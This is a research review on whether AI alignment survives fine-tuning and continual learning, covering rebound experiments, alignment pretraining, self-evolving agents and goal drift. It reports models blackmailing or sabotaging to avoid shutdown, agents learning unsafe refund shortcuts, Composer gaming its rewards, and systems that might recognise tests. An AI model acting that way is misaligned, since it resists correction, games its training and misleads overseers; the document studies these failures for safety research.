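Fast learning could also help the developer, who should need few examples to correct a fault in the model. Broad knowledge might help too. A model that knows a lot about medicine, law and family life is more likely to work out what its developer means by "avoid harm", whereas a less knowledgeable one might learn only to refuse requests that contain certain words.

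If models gain and lose alignment equally easily, learning faster makes neither more likely, and the outcome depends on which examples a model is trained on. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models lose alignment more easily than they gain it, because pretraining uses so much more data than alignment training does.

### Why a small dataset might give way to a large one

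The argument starts from the fact that predicting text and compressing it are equivalent. A token that a model gives probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict a dataset therefore amounts to finding a compact code for it.

Ji and colleagues consider a model that has to compress both the pretraining text and a much smaller set of alignment examples. They represent each dataset as a tree that branches at every token, with each branch weighted by how often the text follows it. A model of limited size can store only the upper levels of the tree. Where the datasets share a branch, the model stores an average of their weights, and the larger dataset counts for more. Later fine-tuning adds a third dataset and shifts the average. The model still compresses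 the pretraining text fairly well, but it compresses the alignment examples much worse.

Under their assumptions, a little further training worsens compression of the alignment data faster than compression of the pretraining data, by a factor proportional to

k = size of pretraining data / size of alignment data.

For the smaller Olmo 3 model, k is at least 130 if all of its post-training counts as alignment data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. The tendency they call elasticity includes resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour during alignment, and rebound, its return towards that behaviour under further training.

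The derivation assumes the model learned from all the data at once, with each dataset's influence set by its size. Real training happens in stages, and the latest stage has far more influence than its size would suggest. Otherwise, so little post-training could hardly turn a base model into an assistant. Ji and colleagues name a different weakness, their need to assume a particular probability distribution over possible texts. The theory gives a reason to expect some rebound, but we can't use it to predict how much.

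### The rebound experiments

Ji and colleagues tested for rebound by fine-tuning two models, Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B, on 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They ran a parallel experiment with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more good examples scored better at first, but their scores fell faster once training on bad examples began, and ended up lower than those of models given fewer good examples.

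The researchers then repeated the tests on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and on versions of TinyLlama saved after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens of pretraining. In models with more parameters or more pretraining, the score fell faster over the first contrary examples and more slowly afterwards. Ji and colleagues interpret this as a stronger rebound towards the model's pretrained behaviour, which slows as the model gets close to it.

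A model that simply learned faster from the contrary examples would produce the same curve. Suppose two models start with a safety score of 90, and unsafe training moves both towards 30. The slower learner's score falls half the remaining distance to 30 every 400 examples, and the faster learner's does so every 200.

| | Points lost over the first 200 examples | Points lost from example 1,000 to 2,000 |
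|---|---|---|
| Slower learner | 18 | 9 |
| Faster learner | 30 | 2 |

The faster learner loses more at first and less later because it has less left to lose, and this calculation includes no pull back to pretraining for either model. Since Tan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from each example, faster learning could explain the Qwen result without any elasticity. Teaching the models a habit that pretraining favours no more than its opposite could separate the two explanations. If larger models still changed faster, rebound would not be needed to explain the difference.

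The TinyLlama result has another possible explanation. Springer and colleagues found that the same change to the weights does more damage after longer pretraining, which would weaken alignment whichever direction the change took. The most heavily trained of the three TinyLlama versions also saw only 1.5 times as much data as the least trained. None of these tests varied the breadth of pretraining, and Ji and colleagues left measuring whether elasticity grows with model size to future work. The tested models had at most seven billion parameters, so extrapolating to the largest current models would be unwise.

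### Does further training lead back to the base model?

A falling safety score shows that a model has moved away from its alignment, but not that it has moved back towards its pretraining. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen assistants, with eight and seven billion parameters respectively, on 3,000 harmless requests and replies. Some training sets contained the examples with the largest gradients, which would change the weights most, while others contained examples with medium-sized gradients or a random selection.

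The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning. It also shows how far the Llama model's predictions are from those of its base model and from those of the original assistant, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions.

| Examples used | Harmful requests that succeeded, Qwen | Harmful requests that succeeded, Llama | Llama's distance from base model | Llama's distance from original assistant |
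|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% | – | – |
| Middling gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |

The models that became less safe were closer to their base models, as rebound predicts. Qwen followed the same pattern, although its distance from the base model varied only between 0.14 and 0.18.

This is better evidence of rebound than a safety score alone, but it doesn't establish the cause. The examples with the largest gradients were mostly tasks with very short answers, while the assistants tended to answer at length. Learning to answer briefly may have brought their predictions closer to the base model's without any general pull toward it. Bach and colleagues also checked whether these gradients pointed from the assistant's weights toward the base model's. They found a slight effect in the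 last layer and none in the middle layers, and they call the result preliminary.

The finding is useful even if the theory is wrong, because a company adapting a model could keep more of its alignment without having any safety data of its own. When the researchers fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks in turn, harmful requests succeeded 16.6% of the time after ordinary training and 6.0% when they kept only examples with medium-sized gradients. Keeping only the examples with the smallest gradients reduced the rate to 3.0% but lowered task performance by about two points.

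### Is alignment easier to undo than to restore?

Ji and colleagues also tested directly whether training a model back to an earlier state is as easy as training it forward to a later one. They fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved each model at an early, middle and late point. They then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. Going back gave a lower training error than going forward in all 27 comparisons.

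However, the gaps were often small. On the safety dataset, seven of the nine were under 6%. The two directions also used different training answers, and an earlier version's answers may be more predictable. Counting how many examples each direction needs would be a fairer test of which is easier.

A model that has lost its alignment may also be easier to align than one that never had any. Rathi and Radford found that a model that had unlearned medical knowledge needed far less text to recover it than a model learning it for the first time. If alignment works the same way, restoring it should take fewer examples than creating it did. The evidence for this is mixed, because differences in reply length largely explained the almost immediate recoveries examined in *An Emergent Mirage*.

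These results are weak evidence for a general asymmetry. Even if rebound is real, it would return a model to its pretrained behaviour, which isn't necessarily bad. A developer could therefore try to improve the pretrained behaviour.

### Pretraining on examples of good AI conduct

Models' training text includes a lot about AI, such as research on deceptive systems and science fiction about murderous ones. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text affects how a model behaves. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on roughly 550 billion tokens. One received ordinary text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI and repeated other text to replace it. The other two received ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices, and behaved well in one model's documents and badly in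 the other's.

The researchers then gave each model two sets of questions. In each question, they described a situation and had the model choose between two actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set but not the second.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
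|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. We would expect the opposite if bad conduct were always easier to learn. The good examples gave the model a strong preference, while the bad examples left it close to 50%, the rate expected from random choice, so it had no clear preference in the situations they covered.

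The difference remained after identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model given bad examples also made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier to target in later training.

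The effect of timing fits poorly with the compression argument, because when the data appears in training evidently matters a great deal, as well as how much of it there is. In one version, the researchers added only 500 million tokens of good examples, all in the last 1% of base-model training. These made up less than 0.1% of the total text, yet after post-training the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% for a model that received good examples throughout. Before post-training, late examples changed the models even more than early ones did.

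The benefit lasted through further training on harmless material, but the good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues used short two-choice questions and trained each model only once, so the result is weak evidence of how a capable agent would behave over a long task.

These experiments concern the pretraining text about AI, not the breadth of the pretraining data. The most restricted model was pretrained on less discussion of AI than the ordinary model and made fewer misaligned choices, so wider coverage of a subject doesn't necessarily improve a model's behavior.

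### Teaching a behaviour before post-training

Two models can perform equally well at release and still differ in how much of that performance they keep when a customer fine-tunes them. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) studied how this depends on when a model is first trained on the relevant material. They pretrained models of 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, sometimes mixing in data from the next training stage. In one version, they then trained every model on text about music until it stopped improving, and finally on text about chemistry.

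After the music stage, the models predicted music text almost equally well, regardless of how much of it was in their pretraining data. After the chemistry stage, the models pretrained on more music text predicted it better. A developer who tested the models only after the music stage would have missed this advantage.

The models with early exposure had trained on more music text overall, so the researchers also compared models trained on the same total amount. Moving some of that text into pretraining made the models worse at music at first but better after the chemistry training. Using some of the text in each stage worked best. Early exposure also helped when the middle stage taught models to follow instructions, and a similar pattern appeared in models with one billion parameters.

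Feng and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simple linear network like the one Springer and colleagues analysed. Such a network may never learn the weakest features of its data. Suppose a feature matters only for music and has strength β. If a fraction α of the pretraining data is about music, the feature's effective strength is αβ. If β is 10 and the threshold for learning is an effective strength of 0.2, the network learns the feature when music makes up just over 2% of the data. Later training on chemistry doesn't change the feature, because chemistry text doesn't use it. Without music in the pretraining data, the network can learn music later only by altering features it also uses for other subjects, and chemistry training then overwrites those changes.

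Mixing 1% of general text into the middle stage also helped, as did dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Both worked best when combined with early exposure, though the general text did less to help larger models retain what they had learned in the middle stage.

If safe conduct behaves like knowledge of music, developers should introduce it before post-training. However, Feng and colleagues didn't test safe conduct, and they measured prediction error rather than behaviour. Their result is also about when to introduce relevant data, so it isn't evidence that knowing about many other subjects would make alignment last.

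### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

Alignment also has to extend to situations that the training didn't include. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure in which Claude models in fictional dilemmas sometimes used blackmail or sabotage to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of the assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas helped surprisingly little until the assistant's replies also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well.

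| Training material | Tokens | Misconduct on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice in the last row resembled the test least, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. It worked as well as a dataset 28 times as large that closely resembled the test, and it produced the best overall conduct on a broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered greatly, and misconduct rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution.

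In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about admirable AI characters and documents about Claude's constitution, which Anthropic says explains the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. This training cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the material wasn't specifically about blackmail.

The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, and behaviour kept improving. But that reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, so this test doesn't show whether the improvement would last through fine-tuning that encouraged harmful behaviour.

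Kutasov and colleagues think the original failures arose because safety training consisted mostly of conversations and rarely covered models using software tools. In unfamiliar situations, the models seem to have fallen back on what pretraining had taught them to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. In one test, misconduct was more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Falling back on pretraining in this way resembles rebound but requires no further training. If a released model starts to misbehave in a new kind of task, it may not have lost its alignment, because its safety training may never have covered it.

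### Does knowledge help a model learn what its developers intend?

The best evidence that alignment lasts through further training comes from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). A model spec is a developer's description of how a model should behave. The researchers taught two copies of a Llama model different specs, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One spec explained these preferences by a concern for affordability and the other by a fondness for American things. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

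So the same examples can teach different values, depending on what a model has already learned about the reasons behind them. Li and colleagues also tested dilemmas in which an AI agent working with a company's email learned that it might be replaced. Teaching a model a spec and then training it on examples of good conduct cut misconduct from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither step alone came close to these reductions.

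Models that already knew the spec also needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to reach similar conduct, depending on the model and on whether the examples included reasoning. That figure doesn't count the 41 million tokens used to teach the spec, and for one model the advantage disappeared once the fine-tuning set was large and included reasoning.

This supports the hopeful argument from the start of the section, but only for knowledge of the intended conduct. Li and colleagues did not test whether knowing more about chemistry, history or law has a similar effect. Kutasov and colleagues did find that variety helped, but they varied the safety training rather than the pretraining. When they added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to the same harmful requests, conduct improved faster, even though the tools were not useful for the task.

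Experience with leading models suggests that broad knowledge isn't enough to make alignment carry over to new situations. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude models are among the most knowledgeable in the world, so their alignment should have generalized well if broad knowledge reliably had that effect. Lindsey's statement is a general assessment from inside Anthropic rather than an experimental result, and it doesn't contradict the gains that Kutasov and colleagues achieved with particular methods.

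One reason may be that a model can know what its developers want without adopting it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, which made no misaligned choices in the tests of blackmail and sabotage.

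## What could change in a released model that keeps learning

In the experiments on lasting alignment, researchers chose the material for each round of further training. In continual learning, a deployed system learns from its daily work, and usually nobody selects that material with safety in mind. The system may store what it learns in notes or in its weights, and where it stores a bad lesson affects how easily people can find and remove it.

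### How released systems learn in late 2026

Released assistants mostly learn by keeping notes. ChatGPT can use details a user has asked it to remember and information from past chats, and OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains how to turn either off. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which automatically curates memories from the chat history. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced a process of the same name, which runs on a schedule, looks for patterns in an agent's past sessions and revises the agent's saved memories.

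The coding company Cursor also retrains the weights of its model Composer on users' responses. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns them into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor can test and release a new version every five hours, and users work with a fixed model between releases. In a trial with users, edits by the retrained model stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

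Learning that changes a model's weights during use is still mainly a research topic. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues write that memory features are already widely used, while automatic weight changes after release are still being researched. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) likewise describes current language models as largely static.

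### One agent, with notes and with weight updates

An online shop might use an agent that answers customers for several months and learns from their ratings of each conversation. In a test before release, the agent might have granted 1% of unjustified refund requests.

If the agent learns by writing notes, little may change for weeks. Then a customer with a weak claim gets a refund and leaves a top rating, and the agent writes down that refunds lead to high ratings. It can act on that note in the next conversation.

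*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a very similar result from a 100-round simulation with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers tested the agent's conduct every ten rounds. The tests through round 50 showed stable conduct and gave no warning, but at round 60 the agent's safety collapsed. Between those two tests, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating.

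An agent that learns through weight updates is more likely to change gradually. When Shao and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models for 200 steps on tasks the models had generated, the share of safe answers fell steadily.

Learning speed matters most in this second case. Suppose each rewarded refund raises the odds of granting another unjustified one by 2% in one model and by 4% in a faster learner. Suppose also that there are ten rewarded refunds a week, and the shop considers its original test out of date once the rate of unjustified refunds passes 5%.

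| | Slower learner | Faster learner |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded refunds before the rate passes 5% | 84 | 43 |
| Time this takes | about 8 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| Rate if the shop first checks after 12 weeks | 10% | 53% |
| Corrective examples needed to return to 1% after that check | 120 | 120 |

The last row assumes that a corrective example lowers the odds as much as a rewarded refund raised them, which may be optimistic if models rebound. Even so, the faster learner is easier to correct only if the shop acts early. At the 5% mark, it needs 43 corrective examples and the slower learner needs 84. After 12 weeks, both need 120, and the faster learner has given away far more money. A real agent would probably change faster, because granting more refunds would bring it more rewards.

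Deleting a note should take effect from the next conversation, provided no copies remain. OpenAI tells users who want to remove something from ChatGPT's memory to delete the saved memory and the original chat, and to check their files and connected apps. The change can take time to spread through the system. Adding a correction is less reliable than deleting the old note. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) documents agents that act on an outdated fact or constraint even when the current one is in their context.

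Corrections only partly worked in Shao and colleagues' experiments. When agents had learned misleading shortcuts from past successes, telling them to treat memories as references rather than rules cut unsafe actions from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. For one model whose weights had changed through self-training, a short round of safety training raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training.

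### Harmless experience can make an agent less safe

A careful reader would recognise the note about refunds as a bad lesson. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether notes from entirely harmless tasks also affect safety. Agents built on seven models collected these notes, then received harmful requests along with the three most relevant notes. The models' weights never changed. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one set of web tasks, and the last column is calculated from those rates.

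| Model | Without notes | With notes | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 23% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 53% | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 61% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62% | 73% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% | 76% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 77% | 1.8 |

Every model became less safe. The odds of a harmful request succeeding rose by similar amounts in all of them, so the models that ended up safer did so mostly because they started out safer. The largest Qwen model was no better protected against the change than the smallest.

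To check whether longer inputs were the cause, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. In this version of the test, 51% of harmful requests to GPT-4o succeeded with notes and 38% with the extra instructions, close to the original 37%, so the content of the notes must have mattered. Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to the notes describing how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them.

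Some of the increase occurred because agents became more capable of carrying out harmful requests, rather than more willing to. In household tasks, 18–39% of the cases that turned from safe to unsafe did so mainly because the notes helped the agent produce output in a usable format. When agents kept adding notes during the household tests, the success rate of harmful requests rose early on and did not return to its original level for any model. Notes about refusing harmful requests reduced the problem but also made agents refuse more harmless ones.

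Shao and colleagues found a larger effect in a coding agent with 480 billion parameters. After three rounds of summarising its past work, it refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%.

### How long a safety test stays valid

A test before release is informative only while the released system still behaves like the tested one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) imagines a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then changes, without any attacker, as it updates its weights from users' reactions for six months. It learns about software weaknesses from security researchers doing legitimate work, so the test of its hacking ability no longer applies. Users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have good reasons, so it learns to refuse less often. It might also learn to recognise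 tests and behave more cautiously in them.

This argument is about a hypothetical system and explicitly leaves out memory, because deleting a document is much easier than repairing weights. The experiments with notes suggest that it applies to memory too. Zhao and colleagues' agents became less safe even though their weights were fixed, so a test of the same model without its notes would have missed the change.

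Chan points out that current safety tests cost too much to run continually, though repeated testing is the obvious remedy. If the system also learns from the tests, it may adapt to them without becoming safer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a system may move from its tested state, retesting it automatically when it passes that limit, and logging what it has learned. Researchers could also check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals remain intact after each update, though they don't yet have mature methods for this.

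Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system develops as well as how it behaves on the day of release. Developers would run it through long simulated histories and use the results to forecast how each released copy will change, in its memory as well as its weights. Forecasting will be hard if small differences in experience lead to very different conduct. Shao and colleagues' agent changed after one refund that received a good rating, which suggests that very little experience may be enough to change how a system behaves.

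### Do agents keep the goals they are given?

An agent can also stop pursuing its assigned task without doing anything plainly harmful. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this goal drift in agents trading simulated stocks. The agents were instructed either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, and later received messages pressing them to do the opposite. All the agents drifted to some extent over runs that could exceed 100,000 tokens, but the amount differed greatly between more and less capable models.

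Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models and measured drift as

½ − ½ × (money serving the goal − money opposing it) / total budget.

Drift is 0 if all the money goes toward the assigned goal and 1 if all of it goes against the goal. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted away from maximising profit, while every newer model stayed at zero apart from small fluctuations.

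The newer models did worse when Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its assigned goal, then let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Models that reasoned before acting resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered, so the effect depends on the task.

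Another of their tests shows why a correction may fail. After 15 steps, the researchers replaced the profit goal in the agent's standing instructions with the emissions goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude with reasoning usually switched. The agents that kept pursuing profit were following a goal that remained only in their earlier messages and actions.

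Later evidence from ordinary work is more reassuring. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), published in November, had agents build browser games over several hours and about a thousand model calls, while software condensed their context several times. Late in these runs, the agents were still working on the game they had been asked to build. The rules they did break were about how to work, such as planning before writing code. Unlike in the stock-trading test, nobody pressed them to abandon the goal.

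Notes can also help an agent keep to its plans. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), an agent playing one of the ARC-AGI-3 games never abandoned its plan when it had an external record of its commitments, and always abandoned it without one. But only two runs without the record produced usable results.

Very long runs can fail in other ways. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reviews a simulation in which agents run a vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that broke down, and those runs rarely recovered. The breakdowns were not clearly linked to the context window filling up. They look more like a loss of coherence than the adoption of a new goal.

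More capable models have therefore become better at holding a goal under direct pressure, but they are not reliably better at resisting bad lessons from experience. Shao and colleagues gave seven models records of past work in which a harmful shortcut had earned good feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models, took the shortcut most often, and GPT-5 took it least often. None took it without the records. Most of these experiments used models that newer ones have replaced, and none varied the breadth of pretraining. Holding a goal firmly can also be a drawback, because an agent that has acquired a bad goal would be harder to correct.

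### Three routes to a changed goal

In their 2026 essay series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, Subramani and Arike propose three ways a system that keeps learning could acquire different goals.

One way a released model could change is through rewards that nobody chose with alignment in mind. Developers can remove harmful incentives from their own training material, but a model that keeps learning at work will also learn from whatever its job rewards. People whose pay depends on billable hours may become less honest about their time, and an agent might change in a similar way.

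Researchers and developers have already seen narrow behaviours change in this way. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded those examples instead of penalising them. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor found both problems and changed the rewards. Neither problem shows that Composer had acquired a goal that would persist across situations. Emergent misalignment makes it plausible that a narrow behaviour could spread more broadly, but whether rewards from ordinary work would cause this is still debated.

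Reflection could also change a model's values. An agent that thinks about its values may start to treat them as special cases of a simpler, broader one, much as a person might move from everyday morality to the view that only total well-being matters. Subramani and Arike expect agents to do this because planning often involves asking whether a smaller goal is worth pursuing, and the same habit could extend to larger goals. Saved memory would let the agent keep its conclusions after the conversation ends.

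So far, only arguments support this route. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a later essay in the series, takes seriously the objections that agents may reflect only on their methods and that good alignment training may give them values that survive reflection. It suggests training a model to pursue conflicting goals in different contexts, then observing how it reasons when both apply.

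The third route is spread between copies of the model. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an existing channel for this, stores of notes that several agents can share, with access permissions and audit logs. A lesson that one agent writes down could change how all the others behave. According to the essays, goals aimed at long-term influence might spread especially well, because an agent with such a goal has a reason to pass it on.

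The closest evidence comes from Menon and colleagues, whose experiments with inherited histories show that one agent's drift can affect another. In those experiments, the researchers passed on the whole history, so the agents did not choose what to share. There are arguments that a lasting goal could spread through shared memory, but no experiment has shown it yet.

### Readable notes and opaque weights

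Subramani and Arike think all three routes are more dangerous if updates are unbounded and opaque. Unbounded updates can take a system arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested, and people can't readily inspect what an opaque update has changed. Plain-text notes are more bounded and less opaque, since the developer can read them and can restore the tested model by deleting them all.

*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends keeping as much learning as possible in text that people can edit. People disagree about whether text is enough. The essay cites Steven Byrnes, who argues that open-ended learning requires changes to the weights. Subramani and Arike think companies may keep systems with unbounded updates mostly for internal use, but that competition from openly available systems could push them to release theirs more widely.

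Zhao and colleagues' results somewhat weaken the case for readable notes. Each note was harmless, so a reviewer looking for dangerous content would have found nothing to remove. A reviewer would have to test the agent with its notes in place. Text files are also easier to copy than weights, so an agent could spread what it had learned without access to the model.

Continual learning could also improve alignment. Saved notes give monitors more to read, and an honest agent that remembers its past actions could explain them better. Developers could correct a fault soon after it appeared in real work, as Cursor did by changing Composer's rewards. Subramani and Arike caution that methods for teaching a system new skills quickly may not work as well for teaching it alignment.
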